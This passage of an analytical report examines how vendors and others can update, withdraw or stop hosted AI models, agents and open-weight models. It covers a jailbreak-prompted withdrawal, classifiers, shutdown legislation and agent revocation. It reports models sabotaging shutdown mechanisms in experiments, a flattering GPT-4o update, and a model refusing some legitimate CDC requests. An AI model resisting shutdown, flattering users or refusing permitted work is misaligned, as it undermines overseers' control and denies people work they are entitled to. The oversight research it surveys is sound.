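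These rules seem to have had little effect on how many owners escape. Published rates of iPhone jailbreaking fell while it remained legal, and hundreds of thousands of owners removed their trucks' pollution controls while that was illegal. An individual owner runs little risk of prosecution, so the law matters more to the people who supply the tools. Even against them, legal action may come too late. Sony sued Hotz and announced a settlement in April 2011 (PlayStation Blog, *Settlement in George Hotz Case*, 2011), but by then anyone could find the methods for breaking the console.

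The law has also done little to restrain vendors. An owner sued Sony over OtherOS in April 2010. The court dismissed the case in 2011, an appeal court partly revived it in 2014, and the parties did not reach a revised settlement of $3.75 million until December 2017 (Mirando 2010, later updated). A company that expects to pay so little after so many years has only a weak reason not to remove features its customers use.

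Repair laws act more directly, by limiting which locks a vendor may use. A 2024 Oregon law forbids makers of many consumer electronics from using software to block independent replacement parts. A European Union directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, bars manufacturers of phones, washing machines and some other goods from obstructing repair through software or contracts unless they have a legitimate reason. Such laws could remove a common motive for escape. They would not have helped SPS, because they do not cover trains. Vendors and repairers will also probably disagree about which safety reasons are legitimate.

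Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from December 2027. Where automatic security updates are suitable for a product, the vendor must turn them on by default and give the owner a clear and easy way to opt out. Most people never change a default, so the opt-out may reduce safety only slightly. The Act also requires vendors to deliver security updates separately from updates that change how the product works, where technically feasible. If HP had to do this, a printer's owner could refuse a new lock on ink and still install a fix for a dangerous flaw.

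## AI models run on the vendor's own servers

The owner of an HP printer can refuse an update and keep printing. Users of a hosted AI model can't refuse updates this way, because they have almost nothing that works without the vendor.

The vendor can change the model by training it further, or change its behaviour by rewriting the standing instructions sent with every request. It can add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. It can also limit or close a customer's account, restore an earlier version of the model, or withdraw a model.

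Users do not have to do anything for these changes to take effect. Delivery and installation slowed many repairs to phones and cars, but they are nearly automatic for AI models, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the fix works.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic made Fable available to the public with strong safeguards against such use. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

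Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

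Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable by running a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. He published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Fable replied at 9:57pm. At 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. Other users may have lost access at slightly different times, and the log does not show how much of the delay Anthropic spent deciding what to do and how much its engineers needed to do it.

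The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending American customers too.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past an AI model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the less powerful Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also argued that no vendor can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would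 stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every vendor. The company added that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the power to block unsafe models should rest on a law with a transparent and fair process.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which was defending its own product. If the company's tests were sound, the withdrawal removed little danger, because anyone who wanted this help could get it from another model. The government could reply that it did not yet know how far the technique would go, and that a suspension is easier to undo than a cyberattack. That is a reasonable argument for a few days' caution, but it weakens once there has been time to repeat the tests.

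Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos to return for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day, nineteen days after the order.

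### Fast and complete, but not precise

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it withdrew the model in an evening without asking any of them to install anything. No device recall in the public record was nearly as fast. Tesla was still installing its Autopilot update months after the recall, and Verizon's customers waited more than two weeks for the Galaxy Note 7 shutdown.

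A vendor's control is less certain when other companies also host its model. Anthropic also offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and when Fable returned, Anthropic could promise only to restore access there as quickly as possible. After an ordinary retirement, other hosts can keep a model available for months. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that Anthropic retired an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Amazon kept serving a model from the Canadian company Cohere for 338 days after Cohere retired it. Those retirements were planned, and the companies would presumably act together in an emergency, but a vendor may still need to contact several companies to stop a model everywhere.

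The withdrawal was fast but imprecise. A hosted vendor can see what its users ask, but it usually cannot tell their nationality. So, as with Starlink in Myanmar, the vendor applied the rule it could enforce, and people outside the intended target lost service.

The partial return of Mythos worked more like the whitelist of Starlink terminals in Ukraine, because the government approved particular organisations and everyone else stayed cut off. A vendor could prepare for the next such order by checking its users' nationality in advance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need such controls. Ordinary users would then have to prove who they are before asking a model anything. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, blamed the government's tools, calling the order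 a "blunt trade instrument" that left no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

Classifiers allow finer control because they can block one kind of request and leave the rest of the service running, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the filter would probably reach only harmless material. The new classifier blocked harmless requests even more often during routine programming.

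Even an accurate filter can block far more innocent requests than harmful ones, because harmful ones are rare. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the others:

harmful requests blocked = 100 × 0.99 = 99

innocent requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

About 200 harmless requests would be blocked for each harmful one. Anthropic made these errors less disruptive by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a programmer with a harmless question still got an answer.

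### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering. It praised poor ideas and reinforced users' doubts and anger. OpenAI first rewrote the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

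The company's checks had not stopped the fault. Automatic tests gave good results, and users who tried the new version in a trial liked it, though some expert testers thought something felt slightly off. A staged release does little against a fault that users enjoy, because the vendor's metrics may improve as the product gets worse.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested because they preferred the older model's manner, and some had come to treat it as a companion, much as children had treated the robot Moxie. An iPhone owner could have declined the update, but ChatGPT users who wanted the old version could only complain. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, which was easy because it still had the model. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, despite renewed protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still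 chose it each day. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, that can still be hundreds of thousands of people.

### Changes without notice

Users noticed the flattery because it was obvious. A vendor can also make subtler changes without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects what users experience and the provider does not publicly disclose it. A new filter, revised instructions or a decision to send some requests to a cheaper model can affect users in this way without any change to the model itself.

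Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine AI vendors and seven hosting companies disclose about such changes. They used 29 questions to score each vendor's public documents and services, with a maximum of 37 points. The vendors averaged 16.4, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The table gives some of the results.

| What the vendor does | Vendors out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives versions of its models distinct names or dates | 9 |
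| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documents a way to keep using one fixed version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Flags safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they reach is the one it tested | 0 |

A vendor can change a model without changing its name. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. DeepSeek published those changes, but none of the seven vendors that also run a chatbot disclosed exactly which version its chatbot was using at a given time.

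The study measured only disclosure, so it cannot show how often vendors change their models silently or whether the changes do harm. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. Some secrecy also has a safety purpose, since a detailed notice about a new filter could help people get round it.

The finding still matters, because outsiders can do little to check a vendor's repairs. NHTSA could test an updated Tesla, but a researcher who tests a hosted model on Monday cannot be sure of reaching the same model on Friday. Six of the nine vendors also have terms that forbid comparative testing or could be read that way. The uncertainty about versions is technically avoidable. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, labels each version with a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a researcher can confirm later that the version has not changed.

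### Getting back in, or going elsewhere

Users of a hosted model cannot escape the vendor's control by altering the model, because the only copy they can reach is on the vendor's servers. Jailbreaking a hosted model gets the user a forbidden answer but, unlike jailbreaking an iPhone, removes no restrictions, so the word is misleading. The vendor can still change the model, stop it and see what the user did. Anthropic required 30-day retention of Fable customers' data partly to study jailbreak attempts and close the gaps.

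This leaves two ways to escape. A user the vendor has banned or refused to serve can get access under a false identity or move to another vendor.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and of using the answers to train their own models. It also reported that a single reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic closed.

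These figures do not give an escape rate, because they count accounts rather than people, come from the company making the accusation, and include only the accounts it caught. A false account, like the Starlink terminals that Ukrainians registered for Russia, gives access only until the provider discovers it. But a banned user can replace an account far more cheaply than a satellite dish, and keeps the answers already collected. A ban that comes after millions of exchanges may therefore be too late to stop the user from getting what they wanted.

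Users can move to another vendor without deceiving anyone. The error message that Willison received suggested another Anthropic model, and rival companies were selling their own. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a clause against competing products, but OpenAI still had its own models. Withdrawing a hosted model therefore works best when no other available model has the ability that the vendor wants to restrict. According to Anthropic, other available models also had the abilities described in the Amazon report.

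### Claude on classified networks

A vendor loses most of this control when it lets customers run the model on their own networks. The US military has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The contract forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

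On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during military operations. Anthropic denied this in court, saying that it could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of changing it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

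On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" any hidden access to Claude once it is installed in a national security system (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The limits on surveillance and weapons were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

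By then the government's case rested mainly on trust. At a May hearing in a separate case, its lawyer had warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A vendor with no access to an installed model still decides what goes into the next one. Habits a model acquires in training also persist offline, like restrictions built into a device at the factory. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. There was no sign of malice, and Anthropic helped fix the problem, but the refusals show how a vendor's earlier choices can limit a customer's work.

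Anthropic lost the separate case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

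The two rulings concern different laws, and the second did not give Anthropic a way to shut Claude off. If Claude behaved dangerously on a classified network, the military would have to notice and stop it. Anthropic could offer a corrected version, but someone else would have to install it, as with a recalled car. The Pentagon's plan for removing Claude allowed its staff up to 180 days, whereas Anthropic had withdrawn Fable from its servers in less than five hours. Vendors have control when they run the model themselves, and they can give that up without ever publishing the weights.

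### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to remain able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version.

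Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The bill defines one as interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, a wider loss of control, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to act. The company could ask the department for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this would not pause the order. It could also go to court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

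The bill covers only systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The company must also offer the system to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". This wording fits hosted models well but does not clearly cover publishing weights for anyone to download. However, the department would have to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions each year.

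Events in June had already shown that a vendor can shut down a model it hosts. The bill would require vendors to keep that ability and would set a procedure for using it, including the intermediate steps that Lieu had found missing. However, the bill does not clearly cover either of the events its sponsors cited. One was the Fable and Mythos withdrawal, but a reported jailbreak that had harmed nobody would probably not count as an incident under the bill, so the department could not have issued an emergency order over it. The other was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes both incidents in structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

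The bill could also conflict with the Pentagon's demands. It has no exception for military networks, so the Pentagon might read it as requiring Anthropic to be able to shut down Claude there. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk because it feared this power.

Members of both parties have co-sponsored the bill, but in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took office in January.

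## AI agents, whose parts belong to several parties

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it ran the model itself. An agent is harder to withdraw because the model is only one part of it. The agent software uses credentials (passwords and digital keys) to reach services such as an email account or an online shop, and it runs on a computer that may belong to yet another party.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, explains why the model and the program around it need separate treatment. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the account then sends the email. Someone can therefore stop the program by ordinary means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. But usually no single party can stop every part of an agent this way.

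### One agent, taken apart

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Suppose a baker runs it at home with a hosted model from vendor A. She has given the agent credentials for her email and her account with a flour supplier. It answers customers' questions and has set up a weekly order in the supplier's system.

| Part | Who can update it | Who can stop it | What continues if only this part stops |
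|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Vendor A | Vendor A | The agent software, which can call another vendor's model, and the weekly order |
| The agent software | Its developers write updates, and the baker installs them | The baker | The model, for vendor A's other customers, and the weekly order |
| The credentials | The baker and the companies that issued them | The baker, or the issuer of each one | Anything the agent does with its other credentials, and perhaps work it set up earlier |
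| The services | The email provider and the supplier, each for its own service | The same two companies | The agent's work on every other service |
| The computer | The baker | The baker | The weekly order, and any other task that now runs elsewhere |

Suppose the agent tells customers that a cake contains no nuts when it does. Vendor A handles the text but doesn't know the recipe. The email provider could block the account but has no reason to. A customer who falls ill knows that something is wrong but can't stop the agent. The baker could switch off the computer, but she may be asleep, and that wouldn't recall the emails already sent. Perez describes a similar mismatch in an imagined kitchen fire, where an agent overheats an oven and the only person present is a child with no account.

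He lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the program's connections to other services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. When a business uses an agent, these may belong to several firms. The baker controls her program's connections, her computer and its electricity, but not the model or anything it runs on. Even where cutting the power works, it may destroy the records needed to find out what the agent did.

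The services that agents connect to can also block them. Agents being tested in 2026 reached outside systems, and in one case, according to Perez, the company whose systems they had entered stopped them without knowing whose agents they were. A service's legal right to block unwanted software is less settled. When LinkedIn blocked a company that was automatically copying its pages, a court at first ordered it to lift the block, and LinkedIn took more than five years to win. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one.

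### Pointing the agent at another vendor's model

If vendor A closes the baker's account, she can enter a key from vendor B in the program's settings, and the agent keeps running with the same memory, credentials and instructions. This is escape by substitution, and it costs far less than replacing a phone or a satellite dish because she replaces only one part.

Switching AI vendors is a normal use of agent software. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's control panels store keys for several AI services, so some owners can already use a second vendor. Many would switch for innocent reasons, such as a lower price or an outage.

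The change matters for safety because vendor B starts without vendor A's records and may not know that vendor A closed the account, or why. Its safeguards may be stronger or weaker, and its model may interpret the same instructions differently. Vendor A could also refuse to serve agent software it has not approved, but this would protect only its own model, and the baker could still take her agent elsewhere. If she used a downloaded model, no vendor could cut it off.

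*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it is running. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari found that these ratings hold only if the deployer, the party that puts the model to work, cooperates. A company that deploys an agent for its staff can restrict what they do with it. The baker is both deployer and user, so she can change the settings without going through anyone else.

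### Whether owners install the updates

OpenClaw's developers can publish a fix, but the baker has to install it, and she would have many fixes to keep up with. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 security advisories, or published notices of flaws, between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that 150 of them arrived in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still adding fixes for the previous 73. One update can fix many flaws, so she would not need to install 602 updates. The count is also high partly because many researchers were looking for flaws.

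Nobody appears to have published a measure of how quickly OpenClaw's owners update. Security companies have instead scanned the internet for copies that strangers can reach. By default the program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, so the scans miss owners who kept that setting.

Censys found 21,639 exposed copies of OpenClaw on 31 January. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a scan by the company SecurityScorecard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts that scan's count at 40,214 and reports that 63% of the deployments observed were vulnerable. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, an attacker could have taken complete control of the computer in 12,812 cases.

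Later counts do not show whether owners then updated. A security blog, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), compares a February peak of 135,000 exposed copies with 63,070 on 31 March. It attributes the fall partly to updates, but notes that an owner who closes the connection disappears from the count without fixing anything. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 exposed copies in late March, about eight times the blog's figure for 31 March. Changes between counts are poor evidence of what owners did when counts from the same weeks differ by that much.

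Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, is a more direct comparison, though it is not agent software. It discloses its version number to anyone who can connect, so researchers could see whether the copy at an internet address had changed. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked exposed machines until 13 February 2026 and checked which ran versions older than each of five security fixes. For all five, it attributes the improvement mainly to changes in which machines were exposed. A fall in the number of vulnerable copies is therefore weak evidence that owners installed a fix. A machine may leave the count because its owner updated it and moved it somewhere safer, or simply stopped using it. People who leave a machine open to the internet are also probably less careful than most, so other owners may behave differently.

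Updating can also be a chore. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, moved users' saved sessions into a new database, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advised owners to make a backup first. The new version included a sandbox, an enclosed space for running untrusted code, but it was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). As with Tesla's single-pull setting, an owner could install the update and still not use this protection. OpenClaw 2.0 also stored credentials unencrypted.

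### Work that outlives its permission

Suppose the baker learns about the emails and decides to shut the agent down completely. She presses "stop", closes the program and revokes the agent's key to the supplier's system. The flour still arrives on Monday, because the supplier's system checked the key only when the agent set up the order.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why none of these actions is enough. Pressing "stop" sends a request, which may arrive too late or fail to reach tasks the agent has handed to others. Closing the program ends one process on one computer. Revoking a key makes that key useless, but the agent may already have used it to obtain another key or to authorise a job that no longer needs it.

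Pressing "stop" may not even end work on the baker's own computer. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which tested several toolkits for building agents, found that the same task could end cleanly in one programming language and continue in another. Within one language, the result could depend on how the program ran the task. A user has no obvious way to tell whether the task will stop.

Cancelling everything the agent started would be too broad. In Zhu and Wang's example, a remote program is working under permissions from two sources. Shutting it down because one permission has been withdrawn would also stop legitimate work under the other. But if it keeps running, it may finish a job that only the withdrawn permission allowed.

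Their proposed method first records the moment at which a permission ends, after which nobody can use it to grant new permissions. Each service then sets up a barrier and refuses any later action that relies on the old permission. The method also accounts for every task that was passing from one service to another at the time. Work with a separate, valid permission can continue. Until a service has set up its barrier, it may still accept an action under the old permission, so the slowest service determines how long a shutdown takes:

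time until no new action can begin = longest time any service takes to set up its barrier

If the email provider took one minute to stop and the supplier took two hours, an order that reached the supplier after 90 minutes could still go through. If a service cannot show whether it has stopped, the method gives the result as "indeterminate", no matter how long the owner waits.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 scenarios. A scheduled action still went through when they only cancelled the task or only ended the permission, but not when they added the barrier. The tests involved no real outside service, and the method needs the cooperation of every service the agent can affect. It also cannot undo what the agent has already done, so the baker might still have to send back the flour even if no more orders followed.

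The developers of OpenClaw have faced a simpler version of this problem. The security company Trail of Bits audited the program and confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), one lesson was that withdrawing access must also affect tasks already running. The developers have fixed the flaws they could act on, but fixing OpenClaw cannot change how a flour supplier's system checks its orders.

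### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To see what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents under the same instructions. He resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and judged the hard cases himself. He then removed incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

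Perez found no stop in 972 of them, about 80%. He counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so this is not the share of harmful systems that kept running indefinitely. A car crash that was over in seconds counts as unstopped. So does a case in which a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping centre, even though the centre took its robots out of service within days.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies or other private institutions, 58 were orders from regulators or governments, and 41 came from courts. Platforms and cloud companies cut off another 34 systems. Only 32 stops used a built-in technical cut-off, the closest thing to a "kill switch".

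Perez asked what had been missing in the cases where nobody stopped the system. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but nobody had the authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) to carry it out. For agents, technology was more often what was missing, in 30 of 35 cases.

That result may not apply to the baker's software agent, because Perez's definition of an agent includes machines that act on their own in the physical world. The 30 cases involved fifteen vehicles, eight robots, one other system and only six software agents, too few to show what software agents usually lack. In his examples of a car and a robot, the missing technology was a way to detect the danger in time. The baker's problem is different because most of the means to stop her agent exist but belong to different people.

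Perez gives several other reasons for caution. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to be reported. The two models' labels matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When he rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the labels had matched, he changed five. He also classified cases involving deepfakes and similar content as lacking the legal authority for a stop rather than the technology, which strongly affects the overall split. He had not registered the comparison between agents and other systems as a hypothesis in advance, and it relies on the least reliable of his labels.

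Some researchers also worry that a model might resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. He warns that such tests are artificial, and he found only two cases of resistance among the 1,213 incidents. The baker can still unplug her computer, though this would not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere.

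### Laws written for one switch

Perez also examined forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Seven include a binding requirement to stop something: two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, and one law each from the European Union, California and Vietnam. Only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean law require stopping an AI system in operation. The other four require stopping something else. California's law, for example, requires a vendor to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output.

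The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. A business using such a system must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think it is dangerous. The Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to act, because a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original company still runs the model.

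None of the forty provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not fully solve this, because its emergency orders would go to the company operating the AI, not to those supplying the computing power or carrying the agent's requests to other services. But the survey leaves out general laws that can also stop AI, including the vehicle codes that let regulators suspend driverless cars, so it understates the legal powers over vehicles. Vehicles made up half of the 30 agent cases that lacked technology.

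An authority that wants to stop an agent also has to know who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a service, but not who is legally answerable for what it did. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to a responsible person or company, and acknowledges that the design still needs testing in practice. A register would be least useful against people who did not sign up.

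Perez would require everyone who controls part of an agent to keep the ability to stop it, and to agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into use. Authorities could order a halt in an emergency. Without such duties, a shutdown depends on voluntary cooperation, as it did when companies worked together against the Conficker computer worm after 2008. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Legal duties could compel cloud companies and model vendors to act, but would be much harder to enforce against every owner of a home computer.

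Letting more people stop an agent gives an impostor more people to imitate. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over control of its system to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. He argues that a separate mechanism the agent cannot influence should check who is giving an order to stop and carry it out.

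## Models whose weights users have downloaded

If the baker ran her agent on a downloaded model, no vendor could switch that model off. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies publish the weights of some of their models, and in August 2025 OpenAI did so for the first time since 2019. Anthropic cannot see or change Claude on a classified network either, but it knows which customer has the model, while a vendor that publishes weights usually does not know who has them.

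By the definition of escape used for phones and trucks, the escape rate for downloaded models is 100% from the first day. The vendor gave up control of every downloaded copy, so users didn't have to bypass any restrictions to escape. Some users then remove the safeguards that the vendor trained into the model, which is closer to jailbreaking an iPhone.

### What is left of the vendor's powers

When a model runs on a user's own computer, the requests need not leave it, so the vendor cannot see them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can centrally monitor such models, so researchers struggle to learn how people use them and what harm results. The download may also leave little trace. Some vendors require users to log in before downloading the weights, but Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Uncensored AI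 in the Wild* that third parties who post copies do not always require this.

The vendor can limit what a model will do only before release. Filters that run alongside the model are the weakest limit, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. Refusals learned in training last longer because they are part of the weights, but users can alter the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that someone with enough time and data can undo any model's safeguards. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a vendor that cannot see what users do will rarely know who has broken it.

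A vendor can correct a fault by publishing a new version, but it cannot make users install that version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with hosted models, which the host can fix for everyone at once. It adds that companies which build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Many users will move to a new version anyway because it works better, so an ordinary fault may gradually disappear from use. But a user who likes the old version because of its fault, such as a willingness to answer dangerous questions, has good reason to keep it.

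The ability to withdraw a model is the power a vendor loses most completely. Bengio and colleagues state that once weights are public, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI could restore the earlier version, but it had no way to roll back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

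OpenAI has not tried to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison concerns what it could do in an emergency. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI tested for the worst case before release by training versions of the model for harmful purposes, and it reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Such tests matter more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the vendor cannot act on anything it learns later. They are also difficult, since new abilities can be hard to predict and users may improve a model in ways the testers did not try.

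Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers, without downloading the weights. That company can monitor requests, block them or close an account, much as the vendor of a hosted model can. Most such companies seem to avoid models without safeguards. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one such model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts. But 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a company that openly sells access to several. A user turned away by one host can also use the same model through another, or run it at home.

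### Two models that Microsoft withdrew

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* cites a Microsoft employee who said that an internal safety board had to approve every model before publication, and that it tested whether a model would do harmful things such as create violent or disturbing content.

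Microsoft reacted about as fast as Anthropic later did with Fable 5, but several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. In July 2026, more than two years later, one of these copies, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, still showed 9,808 downloads in a month. The copies may have done no harm, because Microsoft had withdrawn the model over a missing test rather than a known danger. But if the test had later revealed a danger, Microsoft could have done nothing more about the copies.

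The other model, VibeVoice, turns text into up to 90 minutes of spoken conversation between as many as four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and removed its code on 5 September. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" but does not describe those uses. It also warns that realistic synthetic speech could help people commit fraud or impersonate others.

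Microsoft also removed the larger of the model's two versions, according to *vibevoice-models*, a page that offers a copy of it. Microsoft had released that version under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files and, according to the page, still applies. Another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, was still online in May 2026. Its uploader had taken the weights from ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, and invited anyone who read the licence differently to file a copyright complaint. Microsoft would have had legal grounds to demand that copies be removed if the licence had been stricter, but it would still have had to find them.

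Microsoft's page still links to the weights of the smaller version, although the company has disabled the online demo. It may have judged the smaller version less dangerous, or seen little point in removing files that other people would post again.

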